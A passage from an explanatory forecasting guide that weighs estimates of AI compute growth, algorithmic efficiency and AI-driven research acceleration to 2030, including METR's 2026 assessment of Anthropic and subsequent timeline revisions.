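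Hyperion now seems to be ahead of that schedule. Epoch AI's dashboard shows it reaching the computing power of 3.7 million H100s (Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023) by January 2028. That would still be slower than the recent trend. Epoch AI reports that the record for a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and it stood at 1.5 million H100s in November 2026. At that rate, it would reach 6 million by January 2028. The record is only a rough guide to how large a training run can get, because developers can spread a run over several sites.

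Finance is unlikely to limit compute growth in the next year or two. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt funding data centres and chips for Anthropic, which announced the project when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Lenders provided $34.5 billion of this for chips. Broadcom, which profits from the chips, agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying. The lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt but wanted 8.5% on the unprotected part, which is also repaid after the rest.

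This is good evidence that investors will lend tens of billions against future AI revenue, but weak evidence that they will provide the trillions that 5× growth would require by 2030. The five largest builders of data centres were already on course to be spending more on them by late 2026 than their businesses brought in. But AI revenue has been higher than expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that they had passed $100 billion by July.

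Forecasts of compute growth differ, even within Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that compute, investment, power and chip production can all stay on trend until 2030, and that the most credible reasons for a slowdown are a change in investors' mood, tight regulation or supply bottlenecks. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't sustain the pace beyond about 2029 without a transformative commercial success, and that repeating this decade's growth in compute would then take until about 2050. Even AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written for a scenario of extremely fast progress, projects that the leading company's compute will grow only 3.4× a year until the end of 2027.

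The spending arithmetic suggests that compute growth of 5× a year until 2030 belongs near the top of a forecaster's range. If growth slowed from 4× in the first year to 3×, 2.5× and then 2×, compute would increase 60-fold over four years, an average of 2.8× a year. At 5× a year, it would increase 625-fold.

### Toby Ord's case for slowing

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks progress will slow for a different reason. He thinks each increase in compute improves models less than people assume. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he pointed out that halving a language model's remaining prediction error takes about a million times as much compute. The scaling law has held over many orders of magnitude, but the improvements have always been small for the compute required, and developers have already scaled up enough to achieve one such halving.

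Ord added in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* that reinforcement learning, the newer kind of training, helps mainly with tasks whose answers a computer can check and that companies care enough about to train on heavily. Benchmarks therefore exaggerate progress on other tasks. He expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026".

A reply, *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, accepts that doing the same thing on a larger scale would eventually stop producing gains. But developers have twice found something new to scale, and may do so again. Even if they don't, and investment grows only as fast as the economy, better algorithms would multiply effective compute by about 3 each year and better hardware by 1.4. Effective compute would then grow 4.2× a year, or tenfold every 1.6 years.

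The reply is convincing about how much effective compute there will be, but it doesn't really answer Ord's point about how much that compute will improve models. If effective compute grows 4.2× a year, the millionfold increase needed to halve the error takes nearly ten years. Whether that counts as slow depends on how much lower error helps in practice, and the last halving helped a great deal.

Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. This evidence can't yet show whether the slowdown Ord expects will happen, because he didn't expect it to be visible in 2026.

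### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Researchers infer algorithmic efficiency from the release dates, estimated training compute and benchmark scores of models that companies have released, because nobody can observe it directly. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes the two main ways to do this. One is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with the least compute at each date, and see how quickly that amount falls. The other is to fit a statistical model of how capability depends on compute and time.

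*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) takes the second approach. In simplified form, its model is

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the amount that capability rises with compute and b is the quality of everything else, mainly algorithms and data. Its central estimate of k is 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same rise from compute alone, ln(training compute) would have to increase by 0.297 / 0.168 = 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6. So the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. The result is very sensitive to k, however. Estimates of k from three different families of models give answers ranging from 1×, meaning no progress at all, to 50×.

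*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes the first approach. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. For each of a dozen scores on a combined benchmark index, the paper draws a line through the models that set new lows between 2023 and 2025 for the compute needed to reach that score. The compute needed falls 16× a year on the median line and about 60× a year on a weighted average of the lines. An influential 2024 study by Ho and colleagues found about 3× a year, but it stopped at 2023 and left out post-training.

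### Frontier and catch-up progress

The 3× and 60× figures also differ because they describe different kinds of progress. Suppose a company is the first to reach some score, using 100 units of compute, and a year later another company reaches it with 5. That is catch-up progress of 20×. It doesn't imply frontier progress of 20×, which is much harder and would mean that the first company could now use 100 units to get a model that would have taken 2,000 units a year earlier.

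Catching up is easier partly because developers can train a small model to imitate the leader's larger one, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. Distillation means that reproducing an existing ability takes much less compute, but a developer at the frontier has no better model to imitate.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that the compute needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over the period it studied. But at the frontier, compute grew by almost 5,000×, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry contributed only 7.5×. On a log scale, those shared improvements made up less than a fifth of the combined growth. Developers' own techniques made a further difference of up to 61× between the most and least efficient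 developers.

The frontier rate is the right one for estimating effective compute in 2030, because LEAP's questions are about what the best systems can do. Catch-up progress matters more for estimating how many companies, governments or criminals will have a dangerous ability a year or two after the first developer does.

MIRI's figures are also noisy. The individual lines fall by between 2× and about 30,000× a year, and some are drawn through only two or three record-setting models. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one reader took this spread as a sign that the method was unreliable, and suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. When the researcher reran the analysis without them, the average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×, and the reader withdrew that objection. Other objections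 still stand, such as that newer models tend to be tuned for the benchmarks. But the two forecasts were fairly close. The reader predicted that the compute needed to match one recent DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold in a year, while the researcher, all things considered, expected 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

Compute and algorithms may not be separate inputs, because the gain from a better algorithm can depend on how much compute is used. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares older and newer ways of building language models at various sizes. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was about 6 times as efficient as its predecessor, the LSTM, in small experiments and 26 times as efficient in experiments 30 times larger. When these results are extended to the scale of leading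 models, the total gain since the LSTM passes 20,000×. The switch to the transformer accounts for 72% of that gain on a log scale, and most of the rest comes from a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

On this account, much of the measured algorithmic progress came from two old inventions that yielded larger gains as compute increased, rather than from a steady stream of new ones. If compute growth slowed, measured algorithmic progress would slow too. However, the paper's largest experiments were about 100,000 times smaller than the models to which it extends its results, and none of its experiments tested better data or post-training. Epoch AI's article argues that better data may explain much of recent progress. That would fit with the past year, when capabilities improved without much growth in training compute.

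*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) also links compute to algorithmic progress, but through research, since companies that invest more in compute make more algorithmic progress. The length of software tasks that AI can complete has grown at a steady rate since 2019, and so has compute. Under the paper's model, this implies that growth in task length is proportional to growth in compute, so a slowdown in compute would slow capabilities growth by the same proportion. The paper also assumes that AI researchers could not keep software improving quickly on their own.

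| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, as annualised by Epoch AI | Model design, at the scale of recent leading models | 2.2× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Models at the frontier of capability | 6× (1× to 50×) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Models with the best algorithms for their date | 9× (3× to 40×) |
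| Epoch AI, one writer's best guess | All training, including post-training | 10× (2× to 50×) |
| MIRI, median | Catch-up, 2023 to 2025 | 16× |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catch-up, 2023 to 2025 | 60× |

A range of 2× to 10× a year covers most central estimates for the frontier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses 2× to 6×. The higher figures are harder to defend over long periods. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so progress of 10× a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which is hard to believe given their fairly similar designs.

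### Compute spent at the time of use

A developer can also improve results after training by letting a model work on each task for longer or by running several copies and choosing the best answer. Effective compute as defined here excludes these gains, and a forecaster should keep them separate. Extra time on a task helps a lot with a mathematics problem but very little with recalling a fact, so no single conversion factor would turn it into training compute.

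Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while the computing power of AI chips grew 2.6×. It also estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million agents working at once on frontier models. But demand seems to be growing even faster, so using more compute on one task increasingly leaves less for others.

Training is a one-off cost, whereas compute at the time of use adds to the cost of every task. Ord gives the example of a preview of OpenAI's o3 model, which needed a great deal of computing to solve a puzzle that he thought a person would solve for less than $5. Such a success wouldn't count under LEAP's cost rule, because the computing would cost more than a professional's time. The rule makes sense for judging whether AI can do ordinary jobs, but it fits catastrophic risk less well, because a government trying to break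 into an enemy's power grid would pay far more than a professional's wage.

### Four years of growth

With a growth rate for each input, the calculation itself is short. If training compute grows by a factor c each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor a, then after four years effective compute has grown by

(c × a)⁴

The table gives the results from late 2026 to late 2030. All the rates are illustrative.

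| | Algorithms 2× a year | Algorithms 3× a year | Algorithms 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute 2× a year | 256 | 1,296 | 20,736 |
| Compute 3× a year | 1,296 | 6,561 | 104,976 |
| Compute 5× a year | 10,000 | 50,625 | 810,000 |

The lowest and highest results differ by a factor of more than 3,000. The lowest, 256, is close to the 311 implied by the 4.2× a year in the reply to Ord, so it roughly describes a world where investment has stopped growing faster than the economy. The highest, 810,000, requires the trillions of dollars discussed above and algorithms that improve as fast as the Rosetta Stone estimate.

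Raising the growth rate of either compute or algorithms by 10% raises the result by 46%. The choice of rate for algorithms matters more because forecasters know less about it. Moving compute from 2× to 5× multiplies the result by 39, while moving algorithms from 2× to 6× multiplies it by 81. Going from the low end to the high end of the 2× to 50× interval for algorithms in Epoch AI's article would multiply it by about 390,000. Confusing frontier progress with catch-up progress can also cause a very large error. Combining MIRI's 60× with compute growth of 5× would give an 8.1-billion-fold increase.

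The table lets a forecaster combine any two rates, but some combinations are more plausible than others. If algorithmic gains depend on scale, slow compute growth makes slow algorithmic growth more likely, so combinations of one high rate and one low rate deserve less weight. AI systems that do AI research could weaken this link by speeding up algorithmic progress even while compute is scarce.

### How the 2022 inputs aged

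Forecasters at the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), LEAP's forerunner, also made predictions about these inputs. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) uses the superforecasters' answers in the biological anchors model, which AI researcher Ajeya Cotra built in 2020. The model estimates, partly from comparisons with the human brain, how much compute it would take to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. It then uses chip prices, spending and algorithmic progress to estimate when somebody could afford that much compute.

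With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave about a 3% chance that the necessary compute would be affordable by 2030, 20% by 2050 and 61% by 2100, with a median around 2080. Cotra's own inputs gave 8%, 46% and 78%.

Hadshar also entered the tournament's forecasts into Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, which estimates the compute requirement from scaling laws. The model has no input that matches the tournament's question about chip prices, so Hadshar could use only the forecasts for spending and algorithms.

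| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending on the largest training run | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | 1.6× to 4.5× | 1.2× to 1.6× | 1.4× to 1.7× |
| Median arrival of transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |

Assumed growth in spending contributed most to the gap between the dates, closely followed by algorithmic progress. It also proved the least accurate input. Training costs have risen 3.5× a year, or 250%, which is far above even Epoch AI's defaults. The superforecasters expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million. Growing from there to $1 billion would take 32 years at 11% a year, but less than three years at 3.5× a year.

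Their reasons were plausible. Several teams noted that the cost of the largest training runs seemed to have stayed near $10 million for years, that technology companies were cutting budgets, and that training text was running short. ChatGPT came out a month after the forecasts closed, and the teams hadn't foreseen how much money a popular product would attract.

The forecasts of algorithmic progress also look too low, partly because the question was about efficiency on ImageNet, an image recognition test. Researchers had largely stopped trying to achieve the same results on it with less compute, so a forecast could have been accurate for ImageNet and still a poor estimate for language models.

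The dates remain untested, and better inputs wouldn't make the models' estimates of the compute requirement more reliable. The forecasters didn't believe the dates either. With their inputs, the Direct Approach model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When a survey asked the superforecasters directly, the median was 3.75%, though the survey used a stricter definition, economic growth of more than 15% in a year. A LEAP forecaster should likewise compare the growth rates they expect with the probability they give to rapid progress, and revise at least one if the two are inconsistent.

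### From effective compute to LEAP's descriptions

Effective compute grows 810,000-fold in the rapid scenario and 256-fold in the slow one, a difference of more than 3,000×. The difference in capability is much smaller, because capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute in the Rosetta Stone model. The natural logarithms of the two figures are 13.6 and 5.5, so the rapid scenario gains about two and a half times as much capability as the slow one. If better algorithms count as more compute, Ord's rule implies that the remaining prediction error would halve in the rapid scenario and fall by about a quarter in the slow one.

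Forecasters can't learn from any scaling law how low the error must be before AI can finish almost all five-day software jobs. Growth of 10,000× could be enough for the rapid scenario, or growth of 810,000× could be enough only for the moderate one. Forecasters should therefore give each growth path some chance of leading to each scenario.

The link is probably closest for software and mathematics, where a computer can check millions of attempts without human help. It is looser for novels, since there is no automatic test for a good one.

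The case is weaker still for robots. The estimates of algorithmic progress above come overwhelmingly from language models, and text benchmark scores are poor evidence of whether a machine can load a dishwasher. The internet supplied trillions of words to learn from, but it has no comparable record of touch, such as how a wet glass feels in the hand. Robots can collect such data, but only in real time, and they break things in the process. Simulation helps up to a point. More training compute also doesn't improve a robot's battery or gripper.

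LEAP's rule that one capable system is enough removes one obstacle, mass production. Epoch AI has studied how fast factories and component suppliers could scale up robot output, but that speed matters more for adoption than for choosing a scenario. Someone forecasting the robot rows should look at how quickly robots are improving at household tasks, and use effective compute mainly for the rest of the table.

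## Deciding how far AI speeds up its own research

The growth paths in the previous section's table hold their rates constant for four years, but the rates won't stay constant if AI systems do a growing share of AI research, because better AI would then bring the next improvement sooner. A forecaster can express this as an AI-attributable acceleration, the factor by which AI systems' own work speeds up AI progress compared with the historical pace. At 1×, AI makes no difference, and at 2×, one year brings two years' worth of progress at the historical pace.

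### The feedback loop

Researchers improve AI by thinking of changes to the training methods, writing the code, testing the changes on small models and keeping the ones that work. Each change they keep raises algorithmic efficiency, so the next model is more capable for the same compute. That model can take over more of the coding and testing, so the next improvement comes sooner.

Two things slow this loop down. Doubling the number of researchers doesn't double the rate of discovery, since some of them duplicate each other's work, and discoveries get harder once people have made the easy ones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a standard economic model of innovation that includes both effects. Rearranged slightly, it is

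g = L^λ × A^(−β)

where A is the level of the software (its algorithmic efficiency), g is the growth rate of A, and L is the amount of research labour. λ is the return to research effort and β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make the software improve about 1.5 times as fast. If β is 0.5, every doubling of A lowers the growth rate by 29% unless extra researchers make up for it.

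Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software that is twice as efficient lets those chips do the work of twice as many researchers, L grows in proportion to A, and the rule becomes

g = k·A^(λ−β)

where k sets the initial pace. When λ is greater than β, growth speeds up as the software improves. When β is greater, each improvement still helps with the next one, but by too little to offset the growing difficulty, and progress slows down.

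Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient. Under this rule, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows two cases in which the first doubling takes six months.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 0.93 times as long | 1.23 times as long |
| Tenth doubling | 3.2 months | 39 months |
| All ten doublings | about 45 months | about 182 months |

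Ten doublings at a steady six months each would take 60 months, so the accelerating loop saves only 15 months in this example. If the loop continued forever, though, the doublings would get short enough for infinitely many to fit into about 90 months. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this runaway growth, which some physical limit would have to stop in practice.

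λ and β determine how the pace changes after automation, but not how fast it is to begin with. A company that replaced a thousand researchers with the equivalent of a million would start from a much higher k. It could make years of progress in a few months even if the loop then faded.

### Is the loop strong enough?

λ exceeds β when their ratio is above 1, and the ratio is easier to estimate than either number. Cunningham and colleagues show that, over a long period of steady growth, λ/β equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They cite estimates that staff numbers at leading developers have grown 2× to 3× a year and the stock of AI chips about 3.3×. If total research effort grew 2.5× a year and efficiency doubled, the ratio would be ln 2 / ln 2.5 = 0.76, and the loop would fade. If efficiency tripled each year instead, the ratio would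 be 1.2, and the loop would accelerate. Estimates of ordinary algorithmic progress are too uncertain to rule out either case.

Those ratios assume that AI has taken over all of the research. While humans still do part of it, the strength of the loop also depends on how much a better model adds to total research effort and how much algorithmic progress adds to the model's capability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the combined effect using Epoch AI's capabilities index. They find that progress would keep accelerating without more staff or compute if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They put the actual gain since coding agents came out at roughly 9% per point. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, that would multiply productivity by 3.3 in a year, whereas a self-sustaining loop would require a factor of about 7.

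The 9% figure relies on engineers' unreliable reports of how much AI helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure has been rising. They conclude that the loop is too weak to sustain itself now but could soon become strong enough.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) works out a reproduction number for AI research, similar to the one for epidemics, which is above 1 when improvements amplify each other from one generation of models to the next. Progress can be fast while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress speed up. A faster or steady trend therefore doesn't prove whether AI self-improvement can sustain itself.

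### How scarce compute could stop the loop

The growth rule includes labour as the only input to research, but researchers also need a lot of compute to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

To see how this could matter, suppose that labour L and experimental compute E combine into research effort R like this:

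R = 1 / (0.5/L + 0.5/E)

If L and E both start at 1, so does R. Ten times as much labour with the same compute raises R to 1.8, and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98. Even unlimited labour can't raise R above 2, because the AI researchers wouldn't have enough chips to test all their ideas.

Once R reaches its ceiling, better software no longer adds to research effort, but ideas keep getting harder to find. The exponent in the growth rule falls from λ−β to −β. With β at 0.5, ten doublings would take 449 months (more than 37 years) if the first took six months, compared with 45 months when only labour mattered.

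The formula and its weights are only an illustration. Labour may substitute for compute better than the formula implies, for instance if AI systems can learn as much from a few well-designed experiments as human researchers learn from many. In 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well labour substitutes for compute, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

Better algorithms might also reduce the compute each experiment needs, which would let software improvements raise research effort again. That works only if small experiments are a good guide to what happens in large models, which they were not for the transformer.

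The shortage can also ease as more capable models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate feedback loop. It is slower than the software loop because making chips and building data centres takes time.

AI could also help with some parts of research much more than others, which would produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. If training a model involves two costly processes and AI improves only one, the other eventually accounts for nearly all of the cost. Other improvements are limited in size. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency. AI probably helps most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with inventing new model designs.

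### What forecasters expected in 2025

In August 2025, the non-profit METR published a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute on how far AI might speed up its own research. They asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters for the probability that AI progress would speed up at least threefold.

The study defined a threefold acceleration as a two-year period before 2029 in which effective compute grows by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Because growth compounds, meeting this definition means cubing the annual growth factor rather than tripling it. If effective compute had grown 10× a year from 2018 to 2024, it would have to grow at least 1,000× a year during the two-year period.

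| Assumption | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended research projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |
| AI beats humans on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks | Little change | Little change |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | Above 50% | Some remained much more sceptical |

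RE-Bench made little difference because many participants already expected AI to beat it by 2027. Success on month-long projects brought the two groups' views much closer together, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed theirs.

Both groups thought that physical compute was unlikely to accelerate much, and that most of any speed-up would come from post-training. Almost all of the acceleration would then have to come from better methods. If compute grows 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency 3×, effective compute grows 15× a year. A threefold acceleration means growth of 15³, or 3,375×, a year. With compute still growing 5×, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 675× a year, about six times as fast as 3× on a log scale.

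The groups disagreed far more about what an acceleration would do to society. The study asked about four extreme events, including the world's energy use doubling or halving in one year and a disaster on the scale of COVID. For every event, the experts' median estimate was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. When asked to assume a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration, both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, so the experts' remained many times higher.

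The participants' written reasons help explain this. The experts mostly took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and expected AGI to transform energy use. The superforecasters were split on whether it implied AGI. They also doubted that AGI would transform energy use, because of physical and technical barriers and human intervention. The economists later surveyed by Karger and colleagues showed a similar pattern.

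With so few participants, one or two people could shift a median considerably, and answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude. The experts also weren't typical AI researchers. All had experience forecasting AI trends, but only one had a doctorate in computer science. METR also saw signs that some participants had interpreted the definitions differently.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

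Much better evidence about the present came from inside Anthropic in 2026. The company's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic meets this threshold when overall capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause of the speedup.

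In the public version of an August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below 2 and it called a value above 2 plausible. In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5× or more, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

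By then Anthropic had invited METR to make its own assessment. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined internal data on benchmark scores, compute, headcount and the use of AI, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

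In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3× or 3×. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

The twofold figure comes mainly from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference to newer models that METR included and Anthropic had not yet released.

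Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the data, and is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR names other possible errors in both directions. The index favours tasks whose results are easy to check, so progress on messier work may be slower, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. On the other hand, the index has sometimes risen less than real-world usefulness, and further automation could already be speeding up progress.

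METR's 2× and Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" are closer than they sound. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, using figures in the company's private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, believes that Anthropic has now crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic says only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

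### What Anthropic redacted

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz reports that METR's full version was about 100 pages long, and that the redactions included the detailed description of METR's data and the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says the redactions also removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure.

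Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions is that the information could help other developers move faster. Co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to achieve it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his statement, in which he also agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

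METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own team disagreed about it. METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, but it isn't confident in that conclusion because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

The staff surveys are limited evidence of how much AI speeds up research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because they came from quick, informal polls and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by as much. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey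 for its small sample and its framing.

The research formula shows how a 12× gain for individuals could become a much smaller gain in overall progress. Suppose again that compute grows 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency normally grows 3×, with λ at 0.6. If research depended only on labour, 12 times as much labour would make overall progress about 2.4 times as fast. If experimental compute were as scarce as in the earlier example, progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast. METR's estimate lies between the two, so limited compute could be slowing the company's progress even if the employees were right about their own gains.

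### Is AI really the cause?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the trend first steepened. According to Rodriguez, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted.

In November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. Perhaps Anthropic simply got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning a year later than OpenAI. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced this kind of training. Anthropic's models showed no such change then, but showed a very similar one in late 2025.

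This explanation fits what researchers knew before METR's assessment. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and identified reasoning models as the driver. The explanation also weakens the argument from persistence, since OpenAI's faster trend continued long after 2024, when AI agents were still too weak to do much research.

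If AI assistance now doubles the pace of research, OpenAI should have sped up a second time, because it also uses its own models heavily. nostalgebraist sees no second acceleration at the frontier. This is good evidence against a large effect across the industry, but public scores omit unreleased models. Including its unreleased models raised Anthropic's estimate from 1.7 to 1.9, and including OpenAI's could reveal a similar change.

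Another reader, dprkay (2026), found in *dprkay's Shortform* that the chart also fits a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. The models' size would then explain the jump, and AI research assistance would have to explain only the steeper slope. A jump without a change in slope does not fit METR's data.

These objections leave the 80% figure much less certain than the twofold acceleration. METR saw evidence that its critics haven't, which counts in its favour, but it also calls the 80% a guess.

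### The AI Futures Project's forecast

Within a week, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, revised its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues estimate that METR's findings imply an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7×. Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same answer. If progress runs at 1.9 times its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI's contribution is

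1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

Lifland and colleagues stress that a 1.7× acceleration in overall AI progress takes much more than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Training compute also contributes to progress, and its growth did not speed up. With compute growing 5× a year and algorithms normally growing 3×, algorithms would have to improve about 2.7 times as fast. If λ is 0.6, that takes about five times as much research effort.

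All the forecasters in the group now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. The term means roughly AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland's median for its arrival had been around 2030. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

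| Method | Arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste, the skill of choosing promising experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its R&D AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in AI's help to research per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
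| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which assumes that the software loop takes off | 2027 |
| The group's existing model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

The methods in the table share evidence, so their agreement is weaker support for the dates than it looks. Several start from METR's estimate, and others use Anthropic's own ratings or its employees' impressions. If AI caused much less of the acceleration than METR thinks, most of these dates would be later.

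METR's estimate also came as a great surprise to the group's model. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of 1.7× or more by November 2026. Keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate treats that estimate as correct, but a surprising measurement can also be wrong. Suppose that METR would report about 2× with 60% probability if AI's contribution were really that large, and with 10% probability if it weren't. Starting from 4%, the chance that the contribution is that large would rise only to

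(0.04 × 0.6) / (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 20%

Lifland and colleagues could fairly reply that the old model was wrong, and they do suspect some of its parameters. Starting from 20% instead of 4% would give an answer of 60%. How far to follow them depends largely on how much weight the earlier forecast deserves. Others had also expected less: Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15× to 1.3× for the year, and in the spring Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI was making researchers noticeably more productive but probably not enough for a large acceleration.

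In a later post, Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thought the shift towards shorter timelines was right but worried that some people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default. He reported that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected very rapid progress very soon and wanted developers to pause.

### Using an acceleration in the forecast

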